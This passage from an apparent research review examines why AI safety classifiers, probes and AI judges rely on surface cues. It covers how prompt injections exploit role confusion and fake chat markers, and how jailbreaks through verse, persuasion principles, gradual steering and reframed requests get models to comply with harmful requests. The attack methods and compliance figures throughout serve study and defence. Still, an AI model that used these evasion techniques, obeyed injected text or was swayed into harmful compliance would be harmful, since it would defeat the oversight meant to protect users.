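The logarithm measures how much more common the label is among prompts with the word than among all prompts. The factor in front gives more weight to frequent words. Suppose half of all prompts are harmless. If a word occurs in 10% of prompts, and 90% of those prompts are harmless, it scores 0.09 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.053. A word that occurs in 0.1% of prompts, all of them harmless, scores about 0.0007, even though it is a more reliable sign of a harmless prompt.

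In WildGuard's training data, the strongest signs of a harmless prompt include the question mark and words such as "what" and "how". The harmless prompts are typically questions and the harmful ones are typically commands. Chat models also refuse harmful questions less often than harmful commands, so phrasing a harmful request as a question may make both the classifier and the chat model less likely to block it. Tasawong and colleagues tested individual words, not rephrased requests, so the size of any overlap between the two weaknesses is unknown.

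They appended up to 100 words typical of harmless prompts to 683 harmful ones. NemoGuard wrongly accepted as many as 135 of these and WildGuard as many as 20. Based on their usual accuracy on the same benchmark, they would have accepted about 40 and 5 without the extra words, so the error rate rose from about 6% to 20% for NemoGuard and from about 1% to 3% for WildGuard. Resistance to one shortcut evidently doesn't reliably predict resistance to another. WildGuard resisted the added words well, even though refusals in a response easily mislead it. NemoGuard was more vulnerable to them, although it comes from the same work as the Aegis2 data that seemed to protect guards against refusal language.

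The opposite error also appeared when Tasawong and colleagues made meaningless prompts by stringing together words typical of harmful ones. Both guards generally rejected more of these prompts as the number of words grew, and more of these than of prompts made from random words.

Of the prompts that the safety classifier WildGuard flagged, 98% were harmful on XSTest, compared with 40% on OR-Bench, another test of over-refusal. Tasawong and colleagues link this gap to vocabulary. Words typical of harmless training prompts make up 29% of the harmless prompts in XSTest but 15% of those in OR-Bench. The link is plausible, but the share of flagged prompts that are harmful also depends on how many harmless prompts a benchmark contains, and for five of the six classifiers, that share was little more than half or lower on OR-Bench.

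### Probes that recognise the phrasing of a test set

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that the probes they tested also relied heavily on a prompt's wording, even though probes read the chat model's internal activations and not the text itself. They trained probes on seven models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe used the last layer's activations at the prompt's last token to learn to separate a collection of harmful prompts from a collection of ordinary instructions.

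The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two collections. On two standard sets of harmful requests from elsewhere, they caught only 0% to 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43.4% of those in AdvBench. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases also scored 84% to 100% on the original collections, so high accuracy there doesn't require understanding harm.

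To separate phrasing from harm, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, a request for instructions on making a weapon became one for making bread. They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and ordinary instructions, then tested them on the cleaned prompts. A probe that detects harm should classify all the cleaned prompts as harmless. Finally, they had GPT-4o rephrase the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning. The table gives the probes' accuracy at each stage.

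| Model | Harmful prompts from | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

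Across four collections of harmful prompts, the probes correctly classified between 8% and 37% of the cleaned versions and raised false alarms on the other 63% to 92%. (One caption in the paper describes this accuracy as high, but the figures are low, and the later discussion treats them as false alarms.) Other types of classifier did no better on the cleaned prompts.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned two patterns, instruction phrasing (the typical way these collections word a request) and trigger words. They infer the first because rewording the harmless prompts removed most of the false alarms. The evidence for trigger words comes from XSTest, where the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts, which contain alarming vocabulary.

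Another possible explanation for the recovery after rewording is more worrying: the probe may have merely learned to recognise AdvBench, and so classifies anything unfamiliar, including a reworded prompt, as harmless. The poor results on new collections suggest that this happens. Rewording the original *harmful* prompts in the same way would test this explanation. If the probe classified those as harmless too, an attacker could get past it with an ordinary paraphrase.

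*The Illusion of Intent* (2026) offers similar evidence. It reports that the AUC of probes on several language models fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the most predictive words were removed. That is far worse than guessing, so the remaining text was misleading the probes.

Language models may still have information about harm. Three of the models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether prompts were harmful. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the prompts came from the original collections, which word counts can nearly sort, but the models had no training on those collections for the task. The results also affect how to interpret other probes. The probe in the grammar study reached only about 70%, but it had to separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful, which is a harder and more informative test than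 separating AdvBench from everyday instructions.

### AI judges that reward an apology or an empty answer

Researchers and developers also use general chat models as judges, asking them which of two responses is safer or whether an answer is correct. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 such judges on pairs of responses to 576 safety-related prompts. In one test, they showed each judge a response next to a copy with an apology added at the start. The content was otherwise the same, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology almost every time.

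The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where the responses came from two different models and only one model's got the apology. The apology raised a model's share of wins by up to 15 points, and it changed the result by more than 2 points for nine of the 11 judges. One judge, Command R, penalized apologies. Swapping the order of the responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points, while padding a response with extra words made almost no difference. The judges are all from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

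Although these judges had no special training as guards, most of them, like WildGuard, were misled by apologetic language. Comparing their verdicts with human ones may not reveal this flaw, because a judge that relies on apologies will still match the human verdicts if most of the safe responses in the test set contain one.

Judges that grade correctness can be even easier to fool. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was producing only a short opening phrase, which the judge kept marking as correct. The judge was given the question and the right answer, and only had to decide whether the response matched.

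The researchers then tried ten responses with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock phrase that announces a solution, on five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3 70B accepted them as correct 81% of the time, Qwen2.5 72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%. For the last three models, the highest rates for any one combination of response and question set were 54%, 58% and 37%, respectively. Qwen2.5 72B agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, which again shows that such agreement doesn't guarantee that a model will reject empty responses.

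Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models graded well and made relatively few false acceptances, while the 32B and 72B models accepted empty answers more often. Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably help. Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped at least in mathematics, where it cut Qwen2.5 72B's false acceptances on a set of school problems from 88% to zero. One guess that would explain both the effect of size and the benefit of removing the question is that a large judge given the question may solve it, find that its own solution matches the right answer, and accept the response without properly checking it.

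### What this does to measured attack rates

Jailbreak studies usually use a guard or an AI judge to label their thousands of answers. *Mood Matters*, the study of grammatical forms, used WildGuard. If WildGuard treats refusal language as a sign that an answer is harmless, studies that rely on it may undercount harmful compliance. This is an inference from Feng and colleagues' results, which come from adding sentences to existing responses, not from measuring undercounting in a jailbreak study.

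Suppose two models each give harmful answers to 50 of 100 requests. One answers plainly, and the other begins every answer with an apologetic refusal and then helps. At the rates that Feng and colleagues measured, WildGuard would flag about 34 of the first model's harmful answers and 15 of the second's. The second model would appear less than half as harmful, although both gave the same number of harmful answers. A defence that mainly taught a model to apologise first would look effective for the same reason.

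The hand-labelled sample in the grammar study fits this concern. WildGuard's labels differed from the researchers' on ten answers, and nine of those were compliant answers that it had labelled as refusals. Feng and colleagues were able to induce the same error, with at least one of their three sentences switching WildGuard's label from compliance to refusal on 51.5% of harmful responses. But nine answers are few, and they may have looked like refusals for another reason, such as vagueness. Undercounting compliant answers would also not overturn the study's main comparison unless answers to some grammatical forms contain more refusal language than answers to others.

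Other judges make the opposite mistake. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated verdicts with human ones on 596 responses. Recall is the share of harmful answers that a judge catches, and precision is the share of its harmful verdicts that are correct. Together they determine the count:

reported successes = true successes × recall / precision

A classifier built for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it would report about 117 successes for every 100 real ones. Three general AI judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The judge with the lowest recall would report about 7 successes for every 100 real ones. Given these differences, the 23-point gap between two judges in the past-tense study looks unsurprising.

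A judge that passes one check on ordinary answers can still be unreliable. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), GuardReasoner 8B agreed with human labels on 95.1% of 2,250 responses to XSTest prompts, the best of seven instruments and close to the 97.9% agreement between two people. The same guard stopped flagging 16% of harmful responses when a refusal was added to them. A test made up mostly of plain refusals and answers would barely measure that weakness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found more generally that judges that do well on standard data can fail when the attack or the model under test changes. A hand-labelled sample is therefore most useful when it comes from the same attacks and models as the reported rate and includes answers that both refuse and help.

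## Text trusted because of how it sounds

A chat model receives a single stream of text containing the developer's rules, the user's messages, the results of tools such as a web search, and the model's own earlier answers and reasoning. Markers in the chat template label each stretch with a *role*, such as system, user, tool or assistant. The labels matter because a model should obey an instruction in the user's message but treat the same words in a web page as data. A prompt injection succeeds when the model obeys the instruction in the web page.

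Following the labels should be easy. The server builds them from special tokens that a user or a web page can't produce, because it converts any typed imitation into ordinary text. To find a passage's role, a model only has to look back to the latest special token and read the role name after it. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that even a two-layer network can do this. But in ordinary training data, user messages also sound like users and tool results look like tool results, so a shortcut based on wording and layout works just as well in training.

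### Measuring which role a model assigns

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that prompt injections work because models treat text as coming from the source it resembles, whatever its label. They call this *role confusion* and built probes to measure it.

The researchers took 250 passages of web text and made five copies of each, labelled as system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool text. They trained a probe to predict the label from the model's activations at each token. The passages were identical under all five labels, so the probe could not learn what users or tools usually sound like. The probe gives each token a probability for each role. The researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness" and the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought".

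The researchers first tested a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, about growing tomatoes. The model's own reasoning had an average CoTness of 85% with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when they labelled the entire conversation as a user message.

They then took user messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool results, which is the situation in a prompt injection. If the labels decided the role, Userness should have dropped to about 0% and the probability of the tool role risen to about 100%.

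| Model | Userness with user label | Userness with tool label | Tool probability with tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Position was the strongest cue for the system role. In gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the stream registered almost entirely as system text, while a correctly labelled system prompt that began at the 100th token registered as only 5% system text.

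### How well confusion predicts a successful injection

Ye and colleagues hid the same command in web pages that a gpt-oss-20b *agent* (a model that can use tools) had to summarise. They varied only the text around the command, using 212 wrappers, and measured the Userness of the command itself. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

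Some wrappers labelled the command as coming from the user, which might help an injection succeed for reasons other than Userness. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that controlled for the claimed role. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01, so a rise of 10 percentage points multiplied the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8. An injection with a 20% chance of success would then have a 31% chance. This is good evidence that the probes measure something that matters for behaviour. However, it comes from one model and one command, and a wrapper could still affect Userness and obedience separately.

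The paper's own attack, which imitates a trusted role, obtained harmful answers to 61% of requests on average. The rate fell to 10% after a rewording that kept the argument but removed the imitation. Across 626 attempts of both kinds, success rose from 9% in the group with the lowest CoTness to 90% in the group with the highest. Half of the attempts contained the imitation and half did not, so even a probe that only distinguished the two halves would produce much of this rise.

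The link was weaker in an outside test. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted the role probes to two newer open models and measured how well they separated injections from 1,000 harmless prompts. On Qwen3.6-35B, the AUC was 0.82 for successful injections and 0.63 for failed ones. On Gemma-4-26B, it was 0.80 and 0.76. Both differences fit the theory, but Gemma's is small. A method that measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction did better on successful injections, with AUCs of 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security company Operant AI, measured resemblance to system text instead of user text, so their test is not an exact replication.

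### Could the probes be reading style?

The probes gave nearly the same reading whether the labels were right, wrong or missing, as a style detector also would. The probes can't have learned style from their training text, but style may affect the same direction in the activations as the labels do.

Suppose a model's score along the "reasoning" direction rises by 2 when text has the reasoning label and by 5 when text sounds like reasoning. The neutral training passages never sound like reasoning, so they score 2 with the label and 0 without it, and a probe with a cut-off of 1 classifies them all correctly. Text that sounds like reasoning but has a user label scores 5, so the same probe misclassifies it as reasoning.

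Ye and colleagues conclude that the model itself uses a single signal for text that sounds like a role and text labelled as that role. As the example shows, the probe readings alone can't establish this, because the model might also store the label in a separate direction that style doesn't affect. A probe trained on neutral text would have no reason to rely only on that direction. The link between Userness and obedience is better evidence, because it shows that the mixed signal correlates with the model's behavior.

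Other work suggests that models can represent a text's status separately from its format. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same command either as a request to carry out or as part of a note to summarise, with or without quotation marks. They trained a probe on data in which the quotation marks went with one status, then tested it with the pairing reversed. Its AUC was still about 0.92 in both models, while a classifier using only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51. The user's own words gave the command its status in these prompts, so the result does not show that models track role labels.

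Yu and colleagues also found that a probe can read a signal at layers where the signal does not yet affect the model's choice. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe could already read the role at layers 8 to 16, but swapping the role component between two prompts at those layers never changed which tool the model chose. The same swap at layers 18 to 22 changed 82% to 98% of the choices.

Probes trained to detect injections directly are also prone to learning the wrong feature. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a standard probe flagged 98% of harmless texts that resembled injections, while a probe whose training included such texts flagged 6%.

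### Wording and fake markers

Edelman and colleagues tested newer commercial models with injections that imitated a user's wording and the look of the chat markers. The imitation markers were ordinary text, so a model that relied on the real markers would have ignored them. When the attacker's tasks were as harmless as the user's, Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attacker's task 72.5% of the time, and every other model did so more than 95% of the time.

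They also used AgentDojo, a standard test of injections against agents, in which some of the attacker's tasks are plainly malicious. A model may decline such a task even when the user asks for it, so they compared tasks given by the user with the same tasks injected through a tool result. Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of the tasks when the user gave them and 29.7% when they were injected, so the source made no visible difference. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most resistant, carrying out 63% as many injected tasks as user-given ones. The attacker in these tests could put any text into a tool result, whereas real tools may filter out imitation markers.

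To separate the effects of wording and markers, the researchers asked models who had sent a piece of text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the wording was misleading, but often wrong when the markers were fake. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading wording. So style doesn't dominate in every model, although it did in the four that Ye and colleagues probed.

### Training models to rank their sources

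An *instruction hierarchy* ranks the roles and tells the model which one to follow when their instructions conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, use the order system, developer, user, tool. Let Cᵢ be the set of responses that the instructions of role i allow, and Bᵢ the set still allowed after the model has considered that role. Starting from all possible responses,

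Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if any response is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

If the system prompt forbids revealing a password and the user asks for it, no response can satisfy both, so the model disregards the user's request. This rule alone does not stop every injection. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page that contains an order to forward the user's mail. The model could do both, so if it applied the rule literally, it would obey the page. To prevent this, an instruction from a higher role must also specify that text from tools never counts as an instruction.

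Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to follow simple rules that a program could check, such as keeping a number secret. A second model wrote messages to make GPT-5-Mini break the rules, and revised them based on what worked. The researchers expected GPT-5-Mini to learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password came up, so they added harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusals of these as failures.

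Across 16 tests, the model's average rate of following the higher-ranked instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the rate rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed about one time in eight. It also became slightly worse at ordinary chat, where it won 66% of comparisons against the older o1, down from 71%.

A model that behaves better may be tracking roles more reliably, or it may be recognising more attacks. The difference matters because training can replace one shortcut with another, as Edelman and colleagues showed in a tiny network. They first trained it on artificial conversations until it judged roles by content. Further training on attacks with misleading content made it resist those attacks, but it began to fail on fake markers, which it had previously withstood.

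A full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, showed a similar lack of transfer. At first, both kinds of injection fooled it completely. After training against one kind, it did very well on new examples of that kind, but training against fake markers didn't protect it from misleading content. Training against misleading content raised its accuracy to 36.2% on a few styles of fake marker and didn't help against imitations of Qwen's own format.

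### Marking every token

Designers can also build the role into the numbers that represent each token. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two such designs from 2025. One adds a learned signal for the token's rank, and the other replaces the representation x of each data token with Rx, where R is a rotation. The rotation preserves the lengths of the data tokens' representations and the angles between them, but moves them to a different part of the space from instructions.

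An attacker who can only write text can't forge either signal, because the server adds it. But such an attacker already couldn't forge ordinary special tokens, and models still learned to rely on other cues. A mark on every token should be easier to learn than a rule that requires looking back at earlier tokens, though the model still has to use it. Edelman and colleagues note that studies of such designs report better resistance to injections but did not test forged markers.

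Another option is to compare the model's activations with the server's record, which always shows which text came from a tool. The server can then raise an alarm when a probe indicates that the model is treating part of that text as the user's. Edelman and colleagues trained such probes on multi-message conversations made of random tokens, which have no style to learn. The probes separated clean conversations almost perfectly from injections that had worked on the model, and did better than the best of more than 100 versions based on Ye and colleagues' design. Edelman and colleagues' probes can't detect an injection that works without impersonating anyone.

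A defence can also make a model ignore text that it should process. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) sets out a test for this. For example, the test checks whether a model asked to translate a document leaves out a question embedded in it.

### Limits that hold whatever the agent reads

All these defences try to keep the model from mistaking data for orders. A developer can instead restrict what the agent can do. An assistant that only summarises web pages doesn't need permission to send mail. Without that permission, an injected order to forward the user's mail fails even if the model mistakes it for the user's. Imitating the user more closely doesn't help the attacker, because the software checks the action rather than the text.

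An agent's permissions are hard to limit because it needs them to be useful. An assistant that handles mail must be able to send it, so a narrower limit could allow only known recipients or require the user to confirm each message. An injected order that stays within the limit can still succeed, so role marking is still useful.

### A plausible check that hid a real bug

Models that review code can also trust what looks familiar. *Trust Me, I Know This Function* (Bernstein, Beste and colleagues, 2025) found that these models overlook small bugs in code patterns they recognise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a related mistake and a way to take the final decision away from the model.

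Programs that search code for bugs produce many false alarms, and developers have begun to use language models to discard them. One warning, about a loop in an Android audio driver that wrote to a 16-place array, looked like a false alarm because the code first checked that the number limiting the loop was no greater than 16. Both an earlier model-based filter and human reviewers missed the bug. The number was a 64-bit integer that could be negative. For example, −2³² + 17 passes the check but becomes 17 when the program keeps only its lowest 32 bits, so the loop writes past the end of the array.

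In Li and colleagues' system, Evident, the model writes a small program that recreates the conditions around the suspicious code. A static analyser then works out which values are possible and whether any could cause the error. The model could hide the bug again by assuming the input is between 0 and 16, so Evident requires inputs to cover the full range of their type. It also checks that the analysis reaches the suspicious line and doesn't skip part of the reported path. Evident discards a warning only if these checks pass and the analyser rules out the error.

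The researchers tested 200 warnings, of which 160 were false alarms and 40 were real bugs. The table gives the results with GPT-5.5. BugLens is an earlier filter, and Codex is a general coding agent.

| Method | Final decision | False alarms discarded | Real bugs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | model | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | model | 123 | 11 |
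| Evident's analysis, shown to the model | model | 98 | 4 |
| Analyser, with inputs chosen by the model and no checks | analyser | 116 | 9 |
| Evident | analyser | 102 | 0 |

The analyser's proof covers only the small program that the model wrote. Evident's checks catch common mistakes in that program but don't prove that it matches the original. Li and colleagues also developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, using programs written by a different model. Even without that overlap, missing none of 40 bugs would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7%.

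Some of the models' mistakes may not have come from shortcuts. GPT-5.5 discarded four real bugs even after seeing Evident's analysis. Three of these errors came from faulty reasoning about how the C programming language handles integers. In the fourth, the model overrode the analyser's alarm because it judged the operation safe.

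## How much of jailbreaking surface shortcuts explain

Jailbreaks have several explanations besides surface shortcuts. In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei and colleagues proposed two that researchers still use. One is *competing objectives*: developers train a model to be both helpful and safe, and an attacker can exploit conflicts between these aims. For example, the attacker might tell the model to open its answer enthusiastically. The model obeys because the instruction looks harmless and developers penalize models for refusing harmless instructions. Qi and colleagues found that a model that has begun a harmful answer often continues it.

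*Mismatched generalization* arises because safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than pretraining. A model may be able to process a harmful request in dozens of languages and styles but have been trained to refuse it in only a few of them.

Attackers can also steer a model gradually, starting with ordinary questions and moving towards a harmful one. Kumari, in *Explained*, cites Microsoft's claim that one such technique, Crescendo, could get past safety filters in fewer than 10 exchanges. Attackers can also use a program to try many inputs and keep the ones that work. The table shows what each account predicts when an attacker rewords a request without changing its meaning.

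| Account | Prediction when only the wording changes | Overlap with shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Surface shortcut | Refusals rise or fall with a particular feature, for harmless requests too | – |
| Competing objectives | Refusals fall only if the new wording appeals more strongly to helpfulness | Some, if a stock phrase makes the appeal |
| Mismatched generalization | Refusals of harmful requests fall as the wording moves away from the safety examples | Large |
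| Gradual steering | Little changes while the earlier turns stay the same | Small |
| Automated search | No general prediction, because a search can find any weakness | Depends on what it finds |

The shortcut account overlaps most with mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes safety training as prone to overfitting to the patterns in its examples, which is close to the definition of a shortcut. But a shortcut can also explain why models refuse harmless requests, which a gap in safety training can't.

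Nobody appears to have worked out what share of successful jailbreaks each account explains. One way to estimate how much style contributes is to remove it from a working attack and keep everything else the same. When Ye and colleagues did this to their own attack, which imitated a trusted role, its success rate fell by about five-sixths. But they had designed the attack around style, so style could contribute much less to jailbreaks in general.

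### Harmful requests in verse

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger change of style on 25 models from nine providers. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each ending in one explicit harmful instruction. They also took 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and had DeepSeek-R1 turn each one into verse. They tried each prompt once on each model.

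Three open models judged the answers by majority vote. Five people also labelled 600 of the answers, and their labels reportedly agreed strongly with the models' judgments.

The 20 handmade poems succeeded 62% of the time on average. On the 1,200 benchmark prompts, the average attack success rate was 8.1% in prose and 43.1% in verse, with large differences between providers.

| Provider | Models tested | Prose | Verse |
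|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3 | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 3 | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 3 | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 2 | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 2 | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 2 | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 2 | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 5 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Putting the prompts in verse instead of prose raised the rate of harmful answers by 25 to 45 percentage points in each of the benchmark's 12 categories of harm, so the weakness doesn't come from a gap in safety training on one topic. But "universal" overstates it, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 2.3% of the prose prompts and 0.6% of the verse prompts.

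The 62% figure is less informative than the other average because the results include no rate for the same 20 requests in prose. The judging also has weaknesses, since all three judges were among the 25 models under test and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. Bisconti and colleagues think their rates are probably too low because they judged conservatively, but they also note that AI judges tend to label too many answers as harmful, which would make the rates too high.

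The main difficulty for the shortcut account is that the poems changed more than the form of the requests. They used metaphor and storytelling as well as rhythm, and the harmless sample poem in the paper is about a baker and a cake. A model that took such a poem literally would have misunderstood the request, rather than understood it and failed to refuse. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate these elements. A cleaner test would put the requests into rhyme without metaphor, and separately into metaphorical prose.

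The researchers suggest that smaller models may resist better because they can't work out what the metaphors refer to. The GPT-5 results fit this idea, with the verse prompts succeeding 1.5% of the time on nano, 3.7% on mini and 6.1% on the full model. The Gemini 2.5 results don't, since the success rates for all three models were between 64% and 67%. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) instead links the results to mismatched generalization, because safeguards fail to recognize harmful intent outside "instructional prose".

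### Seven kinds of persuasion

Persuasion changes the social setting of a request. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning on, for help making six regulated drugs or ingredients. For each principle, they compared a persuasive prompt with a control of similar length and tone. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in all.

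| Principle | What the persuasive prompt added | Compliance, control | Compliance, persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert is asking | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model has already answered an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user has taken more trouble over a favour | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | Time is running out | 54% | 63% |
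| Social proof | Other people often ask this | 57% | 76% |
| Unity | A family member is asking | 23% | 45% |

Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

Compliance rates for the control prompts range from 19% to 57%, a larger gap than the increase from any of the seven persuasion techniques. In the published example, the control for commitment is the plain question, which had a 47% compliance rate. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity all had lower rates. The experiment therefore shows that praise raises compliance compared with a similar prompt without praise, but a user who simply asked might have done better than one who set a scene and then flattered the model.

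Commitment had the largest effect, and it resembles gradual steering because the model's earlier answer leads up to the harmful one. Excluding commitment, the average rise is about 12 points. The other principles also change the prompt's meaning as well as its form, because a claim about who is asking, or how often others ask, is part of that meaning even when it doesn't affect how dangerous the answer would be.

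A spurious correlation could still be the cause. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn from human text that people defer to experts and treat family more leniently than strangers, and that human feedback then rewards polite, cooperative answers. The feedback part of this explanation also fits competing objectives. They present the whole explanation as plausible but untested.

Their earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect on GPT-4o mini, where persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. Reasoning may have helped the newer models resist persuasion, as their reasoning sometimes mentioned the user's flattery. But the earlier study also included an easier request, which was to insult the user, so the two increases aren't directly comparable.

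The absolute rates are weak evidence of how models respond to drug requests in general, because Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models helped with only some of the time. That choice makes an effect easier to detect. The three models are also among their makers' smaller ones, and newer models have come out since.

### When a new style suggests a new purpose

A change of style can also change what the user seems to want. Suppose 20% of people who ask about some dangerous subject in prose mean harm, compared with 2% of those who ask in verse, because most people who write poems to a chatbot are playing. A model that applies more caution to the prose requests would be using real evidence about its users. But the evidence loses its value once attackers know about it, since anyone can write in verse or have a chatbot do it.

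Whether this counts as a surface failure depends on who could do harm with the answer. If the answer would be dangerous for anyone to have, the user's apparent purpose shouldn't affect the decision, and complying because the request is written as a poem is a surface failure, whatever the poem suggests about its author. If the answer is dangerous only when given to someone who would misuse it, the model has to judge the user's purpose, and it can interpret the request correctly but still be deceived about that purpose.

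Finding a hole in a program often takes the same skill whether one wants to repair it or break in. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon got Anthropic's Fable 5 to do restricted security work in 2026 by presenting an attack exercise as a repair job. The US government responded with export restrictions, and the model was unavailable for three weeks. The rewording changed the stated purpose of the task, so surface form explains at most part of the failure.

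### How hard the strongest systems are to break

The strongest systems now have guard models as additional protection. Testers often measure this protection by the effort needed to find a *universal jailbreak*, a method that works reliably across many harmful requests. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described such tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), where his team had broken every model it tried. One model took about 10 minutes to break with a publicly known attack, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes this as a 40-fold increase for biological misuse.

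Protection against jailbreaks depends heavily on the type of harm. On one model, Davies' team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the progress to targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and additional training, rather than to smarter models. In a public attack competition, models' scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). This weakens the hope that surface shortcuts will disappear as models get better at understanding meaning.

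Later tests show how uneven the protection is. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 expert-guided ones, and tried them on four leading models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a risk area, such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

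| Model | From random search | From expert-guided attacks | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Even with no successes in 1,500 attacks, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could be as high as about 0.2%, and new kinds may succeed more often. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

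Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that, among models released in November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 44% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon and 13% on GPT-6.2 Astra. Attempts aren't independent in practice, but iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

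None of these figures shows how many of the successful attacks relied on surface shortcuts. FAR.AI's attacks mix techniques, and an attack could need both a change of style and an appeal to helpfulness to succeed.

### Which shortcut findings apply to frontier systems

Most of the detailed evidence for shortcuts comes from open models, because researchers can retrain them and examine their activations. For each shortcut, the table lists the most capable systems researchers have tested and the models in which they looked for its cause.

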